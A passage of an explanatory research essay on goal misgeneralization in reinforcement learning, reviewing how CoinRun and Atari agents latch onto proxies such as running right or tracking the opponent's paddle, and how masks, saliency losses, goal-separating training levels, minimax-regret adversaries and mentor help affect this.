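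The actor and the critic learned different proxies: the actor learned to move right, while the critic learned to assign high value to being at the end wall. Langosco and colleagues found this by making the wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the agent kept going right and passed through the wall in all 114 cases.

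This is another problem for SGQN, because its consistency loss constrains only the critic. The actor might not rely on the coin even if the critic did. The actor and critic may rely on more similar features in SGQN than in these experiments, because SAC trains the actor directly to choose actions to which the critic assigns high values, and PPO doesn't.

### What ordinary CoinRun scores leave out

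Horsch and colleagues' sparse gates raised the return on unseen CoinRun levels from 8.42 to 8.84, but this can't show whether the agent learned to seek the coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a game in which the character starts on the far left and the coin, the only source of reward, is on the far right. An agent that seeks the coin and one that runs right would therefore earn the same return on every level if they were equally good at avoiding obstacles. A coin is worth 10 points, so the two scores mean that the agents finished about 84% and 88% of the levels, and either goal could have produced that improvement.

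Sparsity could even make an agent more likely to ignore the coin. Horsch and colleagues use a CoinRun frame to illustrate which parts of an image a sparse policy needs, highlighting the area around the character, the position to its right and the coin. But if the coin is always at the far right, the agent can choose its next move from the character's surroundings alone. A loss that limits the number of open paths therefore pushes the agent to close the paths from the coin, since doing so loses no reward.

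A search found no test of SGQN, SCPL, MaDi or the sparse gates with a moved coin or a similar change of goal. Testing the sparse gates this way wouldn't require new training. Horsch and colleagues could move the coin in the levels they already use, then compare how often each trained agent collects it with how often that agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. If sparse attention helped agents find the intended goal, the difference between these two rates would be larger for the gated agent than for the ungated one.

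### Masks and the opponent's paddle in Pong

The closest existing tests come from Pong, where the opponent's paddle is a nearly perfect proxy for the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) measured a 99.6% correlation between the vertical positions of the paddle and the ball. Maps of a trained agent showed that both paddles and the ball were important to its decisions. The agent easily beat its opponent in the normal game, but it couldn't return the ball when the opponent was hidden.

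Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) explain why the maps are misleading in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. A viewer who sees all three objects highlighted may conclude that the agent understands the game, when it is using the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height. They argue that only a change to the game can reveal this. Their test suite makes such changes by editing the game's memory, mostly in ways that should make the game no harder for people. Every type of agent they tested on 17 Atari games performed worse after the changes. Agents that receive a list of objects adapted better than most, but they also relied on shortcuts.

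Masks from an object detector did help in Pong. An agent that saw only detected objects kept playing well against an opponent that stopped moving. In the same experiment, Blüml and colleagues also tried simpler masks and a hidden opponent. The highest possible score is 21.

| What the agent sees | Opponent stops moving | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels of detected objects | 20.0 | 21.0 |
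| White boxes in place of objects | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Boxes coloured by type of object | 8.3 | 21.0 |
| A separate layer for each type | 12.4 | 21.0 |
| List of object properties | −21.0 | −20.9 |

All four masks kept the opponent's paddle in view when it was present, so they didn't work by removing the proxy. Blüml and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are biased towards things that are close together. Because the ball bounces off the agent's own paddle, this bias would make the agent more likely to use the ball than the distant opponent. If they are right, the agent settles on the ball because of a property of the network that happens to suit Pong.

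The effect didn't carry over to every game. In *River Raid*, agents flew a plane along a river, and the masks hid the river. The masked agents scored about 8,000 in the original game but less than 3,000 in a version with a straight river. An agent that saw the full frame fell only from 7,849 to 6,689. The masks may have hidden the banks that would have shown the agents the river's new course.

Even in Pong, the masks came from a detector designed to find objects. An agent that had to make a mask from its own saliency would probably keep the opponent's paddle because it already relied on the paddle, which is a worse reason for keeping it.

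### Levels that separate the goal from the proxy

The most direct remedy is to train in situations where the proxy and the intended feature don't coincide. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization in CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins uniformly over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the goal was placed within a region around the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large.

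The two-feature example suggests that a consistency loss could interfere with this remedy. Suppose x₂ differs from x₁ by a random amount with variance 1 in 2% of training levels. This adds 0.02·w₂² to the average squared error, as very weak noise on the proxy would. Ordinary training would slowly reach (1, 0). With a consistency loss of weight λ = 0.5 and a start at (0.4, 0.6), training would instead stop at about (0.04, 0.94), so the rare levels would hardly help. Nobody has tested whether this happens in a real saliency-guided agent, but the possibility is a reason to include such levels in a moved-coin experiment.

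If informative levels are rare, one option is to train the agent on them more often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) does this with an adversary that looks for levels where the agent has high regret. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and an agent perfectly pursues a proxy that leads to a return of 0 in 1% of levels and the best possible return in the rest. The agent's average loss is then at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum can end with this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. An adversary would choose only the 1% of levels where the agent fails, so the loss during training could rise to 1. The researchers also prove that an agent whose worst-case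 regret is within a small margin of the minimum has an average return within the same margin of the best possible, for any mixture of the available levels.

They tested the idea in three simple maze games. In two of them, agents trained the standard way pursued the proxy until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the goal. In the third, about 1% was enough. In the game where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner, every adversarial method succeeded with 1% of such levels. The strongest adversary, which could edit levels and had access to the exact best return, worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the proxy from the goal.

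The method depends on measuring regret well. In a game about collecting keys and opening chests, where the same adversary had to estimate the best return, training with it worked worse than standard training. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels and that such levels exist or the adversary can create them. The agents saw grids with a separate layer for each type of object, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when an agent has to pick out the cheese from pixels.

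Other methods give the agent information after its original training. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning, without reward, in levels with moved coins. In one situation, it went back for the coin, while the standard agent stayed stuck. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), CoinRun agents could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved their performance. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake.

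Trinh and colleagues found signs that the agent's internal state didn't represent the coin at all. If so, the agent's saliency would provide no basis for a mask to keep the coin. The agent would first need training in which ignoring the coin reduces its reward.
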